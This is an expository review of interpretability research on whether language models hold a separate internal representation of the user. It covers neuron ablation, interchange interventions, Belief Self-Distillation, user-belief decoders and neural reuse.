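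Using more stories seems to help. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) generated 100 for each condition, covering economic games, moral responsibility and communication as well as false beliefs. They report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, which they say the earlier study lacked because its data set was very small. They also found "suggestive evidence" that the same mechanisms serve pragmatic reasoning, or working out what someone means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind accuracy predicted pragmatic accuracy better than general language ability did. A correlation between models can't show that the tasks use the same units, but if they do, a module found with stories about false beliefs would also be used for pragmatic reasoning.

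### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues replaced the localiser with a method that also takes into account whether the answer depends on a neuron. They used 46 tasks in four domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain:

- language, such as choosing "is" or "are";
- formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code;
- physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats;
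- social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, in which a small change to the problem changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". A neuron's score for a pair is

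score = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are its activations on the original and the altered text. *g* is the gradient, which measures how much a small rise in the activation increases the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and *g* is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that noticed the plural equally well but had no influence on the verb would score zero. This technique, called *attribution patching*, estimates what would happen if each neuron took its value from the other text, without a separate run for each of more than a million neurons.

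For each task, Han and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured circuit overlap, the number of neurons that two tasks shared divided by the number in either set. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With sets of 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons in the first case and about 117 in the second. Two random sets of 2,000 from 2 million would share about two, so even tasks in different domains shared many more neurons than chance would produce.

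To check that the neurons really mattered, they ablated each task's set while the model worked on each of the other tasks. They gave the neurons the values they would have had on the altered version of the problem the model was solving. The model lost an average of 25.9 percentage points of accuracy when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they came from different domains. (Damage to a task from ablating its own circuit belongs to a different measure, the specificity gap.)

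| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern held in all six models. The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language also had many in the early layers. Nobody had designed the models to separate these kinds of reasoning. So different abilities can evidently come to rely on different neurons despite the shared residual stream, which made separately wired modules seem unlikely.

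The headline figure of 25.9 depends on the mix of tasks and the type of ablation. Of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain, 380 are formal. Formal reasoning also has the largest losses, so it accounts for about four fifths of the average. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the figure to 19.1. The type of ablation matters because values from the altered problem push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried replacing each activation with its average. The loss within a domain then fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. Removing information from these neurons therefore did much less damage than putting misleading information into them. The separation between domains remained, because the losses in other domains also fell, to about 0.6.

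The modules also have no clear boundary. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, the losses rose to 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 in others, and the ratio between them fell from 9 to 2.6. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specific to its domain, but lower-ranked neurons are increasingly shared across domains.

Some parts are needed for all kinds of tasks. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 90 of the more than one million units in the attention and MLP blocks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were strongly active whatever the task. Switching off all 90 reduced the model's accuracy to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual problems and code, whereas switching off 90 random units barely changed it.

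User inference presumably depends on units like these too, so a module can't contain everything an ability needs and still be separate. Minimal pairs avoid this problem by giving a low score to any neuron that behaves much the same in both versions, even if the ability depends on it. That may be why ablating the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only half a point, although the model had to read every problem. Those neurons seem to settle choices such as "is" or "are", and much of the processing needed for reading must happen elsewhere. A user module found in the same way would contain the neurons that change the model's judgement from "adult" to "child", but might omit much of what the model needs to make that judgement.

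### Whether the choice of tasks creates the modules

Han and colleagues chose four groups of tasks and found four groups of neurons, so the modules might just reflect the choice of tasks. Many tasks in the same domain are closely related. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and several of these pose the same kind of sum once in digits and once in words. Seven of the physical tasks share a template with two worked examples. Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, with words for objects and materials in the physical tasks and words for people and feelings in the social ones.

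Han and colleagues tested whether vocabulary or meaning could explain the groups. They used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups, once by shared neurons and once by each of four measures of prompt similarity. They then scored how well each result matched the four intended domains, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Shared neurons scored 0.78. The best similarity measure, a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted greater overlap after they adjusted for prompt similarity. This effect was smallest when they used the sentence model's measure (0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three), so similar meaning probably explains part of the grouping but not all of it.

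They also ran the 46 tasks on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 solved both versions of a problem 77% of the time in language but at most 9% of the time in each of the other domains. If the choice of tasks were enough to create the groups, the groups should have appeared in GPT-2 too. Overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio was 1.57 and only borderline significant.

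This is good evidence that the tasks alone don't create the modules, but it isn't decisive. GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so testing it reveals little about which neurons handle the change between them. It is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest main model and could differ from the main models in many other ways. The controls for meaning also compared only the prompts, not the answers. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, so some of the social neurons may just make words like "sad" and "proud" more likely. This explanation fits the formal reasoning neurons less well, because the answers to those problems range from numbers to "yes" and "no".

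None of these controls can show that the model has exactly these four modules. The algorithm was set to form four groups, and the tasks left gaps between the domains. Adding problems that mix domains, such as predicting how Ali will feel when a badly stacked tower falls on his cake, might fill those gaps.

With an unsupervised search, researchers don't have to choose the tasks. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters a varied collection of texts and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each text. Their algorithm jointly sorts the neurons and texts into paired groups. It moves one neuron at a time to whichever group most improves a score, then does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves. The score is the average response of the neurons to the texts in their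 own group, multiplied by a term that penalises very small groups.

The groups corresponded to topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues asked for 20 groups instead of 10, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier identified a text's category 82% of the time from the average activity of 15 groups, compared with 79% for groups from an ordinary clustering method.

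Yu and colleagues call these modules "decoupled", but their method assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups cannot overlap. They also had to choose the number of groups. Their main experiments did not ablate any group, so it is unclear whether removing the programming group would damage programming without affecting writing.

The search is also badly suited to finding a user module. Each text can belong to only one group, so a child's question about fractions has to count as either mathematics or a child's writing. But the model can infer things about the writer in any conversation, so user inference should occur in both groups, and the algorithm has no separate set of texts to pair with it.

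### Social reasoning and the user

Social reasoning is the domain in Han and colleagues' battery closest to user inference, and it has the weakest evidence for separate neurons. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered scores on the other social tasks by 7.9 points on average and on tasks in other domains by 2.0. The ratio of 4.0 is about the same as for physical reasoning, but with so few tasks and such small losses the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). Ablating the neurons for other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as ablating social neurons did, and that difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.146). The difference in overlap was significant (*p* = 0.017).

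The variety of the social tasks may partly explain this. One is about what a person believes, another is about which of two people is the boss, and two are about whether an act is moral or appropriate. A model might use mostly different neurons for each. Social reasoning might also be more redundant, so that other neurons compensate for the ablated ones. Either possibility would make it hard to remove user inference by ablating neurons found with a single task.

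The examples that Han and colleagues give of the nine social tasks are about named characters, mostly Ali and Wei, and none is about the person writing to the model. In one, Ali goes to the gym every day, so he wants to exercise. In another, he gives orders to Wei, so he is Wei's boss. The only first-person example in the battery is from a physical task. Someone packing a backpack asks whether ice cream or a clothes hamper should go on top, and the answer doesn't depend on who is packing.

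Inferring something about a user differs from these tasks in other ways. No task asks about a character's age, education or expertise, which a user model includes. The prompts ask directly what Ali wants or feels, whereas a chatbot usually forms its impression of a user without being asked, while working on something else. Han and colleagues also scored only MLP neurons, and only at the last token before the answer, so they would have missed attention heads that gather clues from earlier in a conversation.

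The experiment shows that training can produce neurons that matter much more for one kind of thinking than for others, which makes a user module more plausible than it seemed on the weights view. It doesn't show whether user inference would have its own neurons, share the ones used to reason about Ali, or use language neurons for spelling and phrasing and social neurons for the rest.

Han and colleagues suggest that neurons separate by domain because different kinds of reasoning could interfere with one another if they used the same neurons, and learning one could overwrite another. A detective novel, for example, calls for logic, social insight and physical reasoning at once. The argument might extend to user inference, which has to run alongside whatever else the model is doing. But it is a hypothesis, and the experiments gave the models one kind of problem at a time. It also applies less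 well to jobs that need the same information, and user inference needs much of what the model works out about the task content.

The method could test user inference directly. One minimal pair might be "My teacher asked me why the sky is blue" and "My pupil asked me why the sky is blue", since the first writer is probably a child and the second probably an adult. Researchers could find the neurons that determine whether the model infers a child or an adult, then ablate them. If those neurons formed a module, the model should also become worse at inferring age from other clues, such as spelling or a mention of a pension, but still explain correctly why the sky is blue. The researchers would also need to give the model the same clues about a third person, to check that the neurons were specific to the user. None of these studies ran such a test.

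## Modules as internal states that can be read and changed on their own

Suppose researchers ran that test and found that every neuron that helped the model infer "child" also helped it with spelling or school subjects. The model would then have no user module on the ablation view, but it might still have one on the state view if its activations contain a state for the user that researchers can change on its own. For example, changing that state from "child" to "adult" while the model is explaining why the sky is blue should make the explanation more technical but keep it about the sky.

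An internal state that can be read and changed on its own doesn't need its own neurons, because one neuron can contribute to many features. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory behind this approach, describes concepts in neural networks as modular features distributed across many activations.

### Swapping part of a state between two conversations

The formal version of the view relies on *interchange interventions*. Researchers run the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. They then rerun the base, replacing part of its activations with the values from the source. For example, the base might be an adult's question about why the sky is blue, and the source a child's question about how volcanoes work. If the replaced part carries only the user model, the network should now explain why the sky is blue in a way that suits a child. If the answer mentions lava, the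 replaced part also carried task content.

Researchers score many such swaps by writing a simple algorithm with named variables, such as the user's age and the topic, and making the same swaps in it. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The score depends on which coordinates the researchers swap, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a very small network. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. In a chatbot, *x*₁ might mean that the user is a child, *x*₂ that the question is about medicine, and "true" that the answer should suggest asking a parent. The network computes two hidden values,

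*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the variable for the first input makes both variables 1 in the algorithm, so the output becomes "true". Swapping *h*₁ in the network only raises the sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false", so *h*₁ doesn't stand for the first input alone. The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each hidden value mixes the two. If the researchers undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". The network therefore keeps its two inputs separate, but as different combinations of both neurons.

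*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the rotation automatically. For activations *h* and a rotation *R*, the swap produces

*h*(new) = *R*⁻¹(*P*₀*Rh*(base) + *P*₁*Rh*(source))

where *P*₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and *P*₀ does the opposite. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts *R* to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The freedom to rotate the residual stream, a problem for the weights view, is an advantage here, because DAS can choose the coordinates in which the swaps work best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a large language model, and had it also learn how many coordinates each variable needs.

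Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The answer was "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, so "true" for A, A, B, B and "false" for A, B, C, C. DAS found one state for whether the first pair matched and another for whether the second did, with 100% accuracy. A search limited to whole neurons reached 60%. The state for the first pair did not contain the identity of its first object, so the network had apparently computed whether the objects matched rather than just storing them.

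A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another gave a different result. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car" because "taxi" implies "car". DAS found a state for whether one word implied the other, again with an accuracy of 100%. But a second search split this state almost perfectly into one state for each word, which showed that it stored the two words together and not a judgement about them.

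A chatbot's "child" state could turn out the same way. It might represent only clues, such as a misspelling and a mention of a teacher, from which the chatbot later infers the user's age. Swapping the state would then still change how the chatbot treats the user, even though the state is not a user model.

### Passing the user through 128 numbers

Belief Self-Distillation (BSD), the method of Holmov and colleagues, searches for a user state without a hand-written algorithm. It looks for a short vector that lets a model answer questions about a user whose conversation it has not received. The questions cover 13 attributes. Five are demographic, such as gender, education and income, and eight concern how the user approaches the AI, such as intent, trust and emotional state. Age is not among them. The method has four steps:

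1. Give the model a conversation, then ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. Vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the probabilities. The result, *b*, is the model's belief.
2. Give the conversation without the questions to a frozen copy of the model, the *teacher*. A matrix *A* compresses the residual stream at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers, to a vector of 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*.
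3. Give only a question about the user to another frozen copy, the *student*. A matrix *B* expands *v* to 4,096 numbers again and adds the result to the student's residual stream at the same layer.
4. Adjust *A* and *B* until the student's answers match *b*.

If *b̂*ᵢ is the probability that the student gives to option *i*, the loss is

loss = average over conversations and attributes of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ log(*b*ᵢ / *b̂*ᵢ)

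This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probability for each option matches the model's after the full conversation. If the model gave 80% to "benign" and 20% to "adversarial", a student that gives 50% to each has a loss of 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.19. The 128 numbers are the student's only information about this user, so any information that lowers the loss has to pass through them.

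Holmov and colleagues trained the two matrices on 50,000 conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on *v* identified the model's preferred answer 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes on all 4,096 numbers and 41% for probes on random vectors. In each of the other two models, probes on *v* were four points less accurate than probes on all the numbers. The compression therefore kept nearly all the information about the user that a linear probe could read.

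To test whether they could also change the belief, they averaged *v* separately for users with two different values of an attribute, such as low and high income. They added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations through *B* and counted how often the answers flipped. For comparison, they also steered with the corresponding difference in the full residual stream, and with random vectors.

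| Model | Flipped with the distilled vector | Flipped with the full residual stream | Flipped with random vectors | Pairs of values for which the learned *B* beat a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% | 85 of 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% | 62 of 86 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% | 71 of 86 |

The Llama result is by far the strongest. In Qwen3, even random vectors flipped over a quarter of the answers, and in OLMo-3 the best steering left more than half of the answers unchanged. Results also varied by attribute. Answers about the user's trust in AI and tolerance of its errors flipped at least 86% of the time in every model, while answers about the user's continent flipped only 18% of the time in Qwen3.

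The comparison with the full residual stream gives BSD an advantage, because *B* was trained for its effect on the same multiple-choice questions that measured success, while taking a difference between averages involves no such training. The results show an effective way to write a belief about the user into the model, but they are weaker evidence of what the model does when nobody asks about the user. Some evidence on that comes from the change in refusals and from Holmov and colleagues' examples, in which steering changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation.

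The three models seem to represent users in similar ways. Conversations with similar vectors in one model tended to have similar vectors in the others. The average similarity between models was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 by chance. Holmov and colleagues also rotated vectors from one model into the space of another and tested them on conversations where the two models represented the user differently. The second model's probe recovered the first model's representation of the user 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation.

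This makes it less likely that the vectors are an accident of fitting one model. But all three models had processed the same conversations, so some of the similarity could come from their topics. The transfer test also involved only reading the rotated vectors, not testing whether they changed the second model's answers.

### Whether a change stays within the user model

The 37% flip rate for untargeted attributes in Llama isn't by itself evidence against a user module, because such a module could well link its representations of a person's attributes. The directions for making the user seem benign, trusting, tolerant of errors and friendly in manner were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical). The model may base its answers about all four attributes on a single general estimate of how well-disposed the user is.

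The average doesn't show how many of the other changes were reasonable. For example, steering the model's estimate of a user's education should not change its estimate of which continent they live on. One could compare the steered model's estimates with those it makes in ordinary conversations. If steering education changed the income estimate by more than the usual difference between school-educated and university-educated users, the excess would be an error.

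If changing a model's representation of its user also changed how it interprets the task, that would count against the representation being a separate module. Suppose a user asks how to dispute a charge on a mortgage, and someone steers the model's representation of the user's education from university to school level. Explaining the dispute process more simply is an intended effect. If the model instead answers as though the question were homework on percentages, the steering has also changed its interpretation of the question.

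Holmov and colleagues did not measure this kind of leakage. Their nearest safeguard was to reject any steering strength at which, more than 15% of the time, the model failed to choose an option. That check catches steering that stops the model from working, but it can't detect when a model has lost track of what the user wanted and still answers questions about the user.

We have two reasons to expect some leakage of the topic into *v*. First, the loss doesn't keep the topic out of *v* when the topic helps to predict the belief. Second, about half of the collected conversations were adversarial prompts and the rest were ordinary chats, so the difference between the average adversarial user and the average benign user also reflects the difference between harmful and ordinary requests. Steering along it might change the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, as well as its representation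 of the user.

Researchers could check this fairly easily by steering an attribute and then asking the model what the conversation was about, what facts the user had mentioned and what the user wanted. If the model made more mistakes than after random steering of the same strength, the user state would not be separate from the task content. Researchers could also train a probe to predict the topic from the 128 numbers.

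### Decoders that answer questions about the user

BSD defines a belief by what the model answers when asked about the user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research organisation Transluce instead defined it by the model's behaviour. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its *revealed belief* is that the user lives in Japan. A second language model judges what each reply reveals. The researchers required a user model to predict the revealed belief, and changing the user model had to change the behaviour.

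They trained a decoder to read the user model. The decoder is a copy of the language model with some additional training. It receives activations from the conversation along with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" and answers in words. Chen and colleagues' dashboard probes each read one attribute, but a single decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

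The training examples showed that information about the user spreads to words that have nothing to do with it. In one, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder received activations only from the user's question. The decoder could learn to answer correctly only if the model had already copied the exercise information into its activations for that question.

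On real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which suggests that it reads that belief and doesn't only infer the user's gender independently. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the decoder started as a copy of the same model, so it would tend to make the same mistakes even if it did infer the gender independently.

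In the more demanding tests of control, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder give a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then put the altered activations back into the model and checked its replies. The replies changed as intended for most pairs of values when the decoder used the residual stream at every layer. A decoder that used only one middle layer read beliefs about equally well, but altering activations to change its answer had little effect on the model's behaviour.

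A decoder can read a belief accurately without revealing how to change it. But BSD did steer from one layer, perhaps because it trained its write map on the effect of writing as well as on the reading.

Choi and colleagues also tested the decoders on edits not used in training. They traced the circuits behind the smaller model's inferences about users' countries and identified 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they pushed these neurons towards extreme values, the model became more likely to give the corresponding country in a made-up biography of the user. The decoders' answers, including the single-layer decoder's, changed to match. The conversation text was unchanged, so the decoders must have been responding to changes inside the model.

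However, the neurons for France may represent France in general rather than the user being French. In one of the prompts, the user can't start the day without kimchi stew. If the user had asked for a recipe, the same edit might have produced a French one. The experiment connects the decoders to part of how the model computes the user's country, but doesn't show that this part is specific to the user.

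A later paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), describes decoders that receive the information only through a small number of active concepts. These decoders also read user attributes accurately and outperformed the kind of decoder that Choi and colleagues used.

### Whether the model itself uses the state

If changing an internal state changes a model's answer, someone can control the model through that state, but the model may not use the state that way when nobody interferes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how swapping one internal state for another can make a model appear to use a mechanism it doesn't use.

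Suppose part of a model's activations consists of two numbers, (*d*, *s*). The first is 1 for a child and −1 for an adult, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls how simple the answer is, but ordinary text always leaves it at 0. This model never adapts its answers to the user's age. Swapping either number between an adult's conversation, (−1, 0), and a child's, (1, 0), changes neither answer, because *d* is unused and *s* is 0 in both.

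But a search can also swap the position along the diagonal between the two axes. The adult's conversation is at −0.71 on the diagonal and the child's is at 0.71. Moving the adult's activations along the diagonal by the difference gives (0, 1), which makes the answer simpler. The search would appear to have found a state that carries the user's age and controls the answer, although the model has no such state. Makelov and colleagues found that the problem also affects subspaces with more dimensions.

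In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, since their definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the swaps.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a version of the problem that doesn't need an unused direction like *s*. A language model may have one direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A search can link the two, so that changing "man" to "woman" changes "is" to "are" and the model seems to follow a rule that women take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues found such false links in real models, in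 grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

BSD is more prone to this problem than DAS because DAS reads and writes in the same rotated coordinates, while BSD learns to read with *A* and write with *B*, and nothing requires the two to match. *A* could pick up a direction that distinguishes hostile conversations from friendly ones, and *B* could write to an unrelated direction that makes the answer "adversarial" more likely. The student would then reproduce the teacher's beliefs and the flip rate would be high, even if the model never connected the two directions. The comparison with a random *B* can't rule this out, because it shows only that the learned directions are effective.

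A useful control would be to train BSD on a false rule, such as that users with high incomes are angry, whatever the model believes. If the student learned this rule as easily as the real beliefs, its success with the real ones would be poor evidence that the model contains them in that form. Researchers could also measure activations from ordinary conversations along the directions that *B* writes to. If the model keeps its user model there, these activations should already differ between users.

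Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be as complex as necessary. Roughly, such a map can recover the text from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that produce that output. A search that allows maps this complex could therefore find a user state even in a chatbot that ignores its users.

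The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. BSD does this, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But Choi and colleagues use whole language models as decoders, so their evidence has to come from the tests of control. The results of Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about DAS. When they ran it on networks with random weights, it raised accuracy only if the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

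*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests a different restriction, requiring an independent account of what a state represents, beyond its causal role. For a user model, part of that account could be that the state responds when the user is a child, but not when an adult asks about a present for a seven-year-old niece.

Choi and colleagues doubt that a model has a well-defined "true" representation of an attribute. They think that, for most purposes, it is enough to predict the model's behaviour across many different interventions. This standard seems right for a dashboard, where a control that works is useful even if it works in an unusual way. Meeting it doesn't settle whether the model has a user state of its own.

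### The state and the computation behind it

Even a genuine user state need not come from a separate mechanism. A model could combine its general knowledge of spelling, school subjects and who is speaking, and write the result in one direction of the residual stream. Erasing that direction would remove the user model, but it would not remove any component dedicated to user inference. Successful swaps also may not locate the state. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

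One reply draws on Simon's building, where an observer needs only one thermometer per room. Similarly, if clues about the user affected the rest of a network only through one internal state, that state would separate user inference from everything else, regardless of how the network computed it. Someone could then inspect or correct the user model by reading or changing only that state.

A transformer can easily bypass such a state, however. The clues remain in the conversation, and attention heads in later layers can read the words "my teacher" again for every new token of the answer. BSD's student can't go back to the conversation, so its success shows that 128 numbers are enough to reproduce the model's beliefs, but not that the model depends on them when it also has the conversation. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a blog post on conversations with several turns, cites work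 suggesting that models track beliefs largely by retrieving earlier information. A model that tracks its user this way might rebuild its estimate whenever it needs it, and editing the estimate in one place would leave the evidence untouched.

Researchers could test this by erasing the 128 dimensions at every token while leaving the conversation unchanged. If the chatbot still explained the sky more simply to a child, the user's age would be affecting the answer through something other than those dimensions.

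## The case that user inference has no machinery of its own

That something might just be reading comprehension. Suppose a user writes, "My teacher asked me why the sky is blue." To understand this, a model has to work out that "me" is someone with a teacher and therefore probably young. It has to do the same for "him" in "Ali's teacher asked him why the sky is blue." On the *reuse view*, the last of the four, a model handles both sentences with the same machinery. The heads that carry information from "teacher" to "me" also carry it from "teacher" to "him", and one feature stands for "child" in both.

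The way language models are trained makes it plausible that they have no separate mechanism for modelling users. They first learn to predict the next word in web pages, books and other documents. Knowing roughly who wrote a school essay helps to predict how it continues, as does knowing what the characters in a novel are like. A model should therefore be able to infer people's traits from text before it learns to chat. In chat training, the user's messages are more text, set off by special markers. The model has to learn to answer the person whose words follow the user marker, but it doesn't need a new way of working out what that person is like.

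If the reuse view is right, very little of a language model's machinery serves only to model the user. A probe for age trained on users should then also work on characters in stories. Ablating the components that let the model infer that a user is a child should also make it worse at inferring that a character is a child.

### Reuse in brains and in GPT-2

The idea has a precedent in cognitive science. In 2010, Michael Anderson argued that brains acquire new abilities largely through what he called *neural reuse*, in which existing circuits take on new uses while keeping their old ones. Broca's area, for example, has long been regarded as a speech centre, but it is also active when people prepare movements or recognise actions. If Anderson is right, two abilities differ less in which regions they use than in how those regions work together, and damage to a single region will rarely remove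 exactly one ability.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether GPT-2 Medium, a small model even in 2023, uses the same components for two different tasks. In the first, a text mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the next word should be "Matthew". In the second, the text describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

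The researchers identified the heads that mattered by replacing one head's output with its value on a slightly different text, letting the change reach only certain later parts of the network, and measuring how much the answer shifted. In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* then turn attention away from that name, and *mover heads* copy the other name to the output. Another head directly makes "Robert" less likely. In the colour task, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and many of the same mover heads copy the colour. Three other heads take the place of the inhibition heads and pass on which object the question is about.

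The two circuits together contained 32 of the model's 384 heads, and 25 of these were in both, an overlap of 78%. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for comparing numbers in the smallest GPT-2 shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads, and the head that had made "Robert" less likely, to attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

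This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the intervention identified the wrong colours for the model. The fourth head lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The inhibition and mover heads therefore work together in much the same way on two quite different kinds of text.

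A head that can copy "Matthew" can presumably also copy "nurse" from a user's first message to where the model is writing its answer. But both tasks only require the model to find a word and repeat it. A user who is a child often doesn't write "child", so the model has to infer something that isn't in the text. Merullo and colleagues traced only attention heads, so their results don't show whether the MLP blocks, which may do much of this inference, also serve both tasks.

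### How far reuse extends

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, later located a reference circuit for arithmetic and used it to predict, for each problem, whether models would succeed when the format changed, for example from digits to words. If models judge age in a similar way, a model should handle an unfamiliar clue to a user's age better when that clue engages the circuit it already uses for familiar ones.

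However, even circuits for two variants of the same task may share surprisingly few connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares such circuits, using the 5% of connections that mattered most in each. Their average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.66. If the circuits for inferring that a user is a child and that Ali is a child overlapped by 0.5 on this measure, they would be about as similar as circuits for two variants of one task, so the incomplete overlap would not be evidence of a separate user mechanism.

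One of the tasks was entity binding, or keeping track of which things go together. A model needs this ability to tell a user who is a nurse from a user whose sister is a nurse. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found with one variant of the task reproduced only 39% of the model's performance on a second variant, whereas the circuit found with the second variant reproduced 93%. The loss was much smaller in the opposite direction. So even if a model used the same circuit for users and characters, a circuit found with one might fail on the other because of how the prompts were worded.

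Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether a model reuses components between tasks that look completely different. They gave Pythia-410M long rows of the symbols B and C in varying proportions, followed by a cue to answer "yes" or "no". Neither answer was correct. They identified eight heads through which the proportions affected the model's preference. They then gave the model sixteen reports in ordinary language on, for instance, whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Some reports said "not closed" instead of "open", so counting the word "open" did not help.

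The model got 77.2% of these questions right. Ablating the eight heads chosen with symbols lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, about half the 15.2-point drop from ablating eight heads chosen on the language task itself. Ablating random heads in the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. The symbol heads may weigh evidence in both tasks, or they may only help to produce "yes" and "no". Li and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

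In another test, Li and colleagues kept the same heads and measured the model's preference between 256 other pairs of answer words, with the symbols in four different orders. They counted reuse as strong if ablating the heads removed at least 85% of the effect of the proportions and swapping in the heads' outputs from the opposite proportions reproduced at least 70% of it. Only 6% of the 1,024 combinations met both criteria, though weaker reuse may have been more common. They warn that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting, so the overlap in GPT-2 Medium can't establish what happens in user inference.

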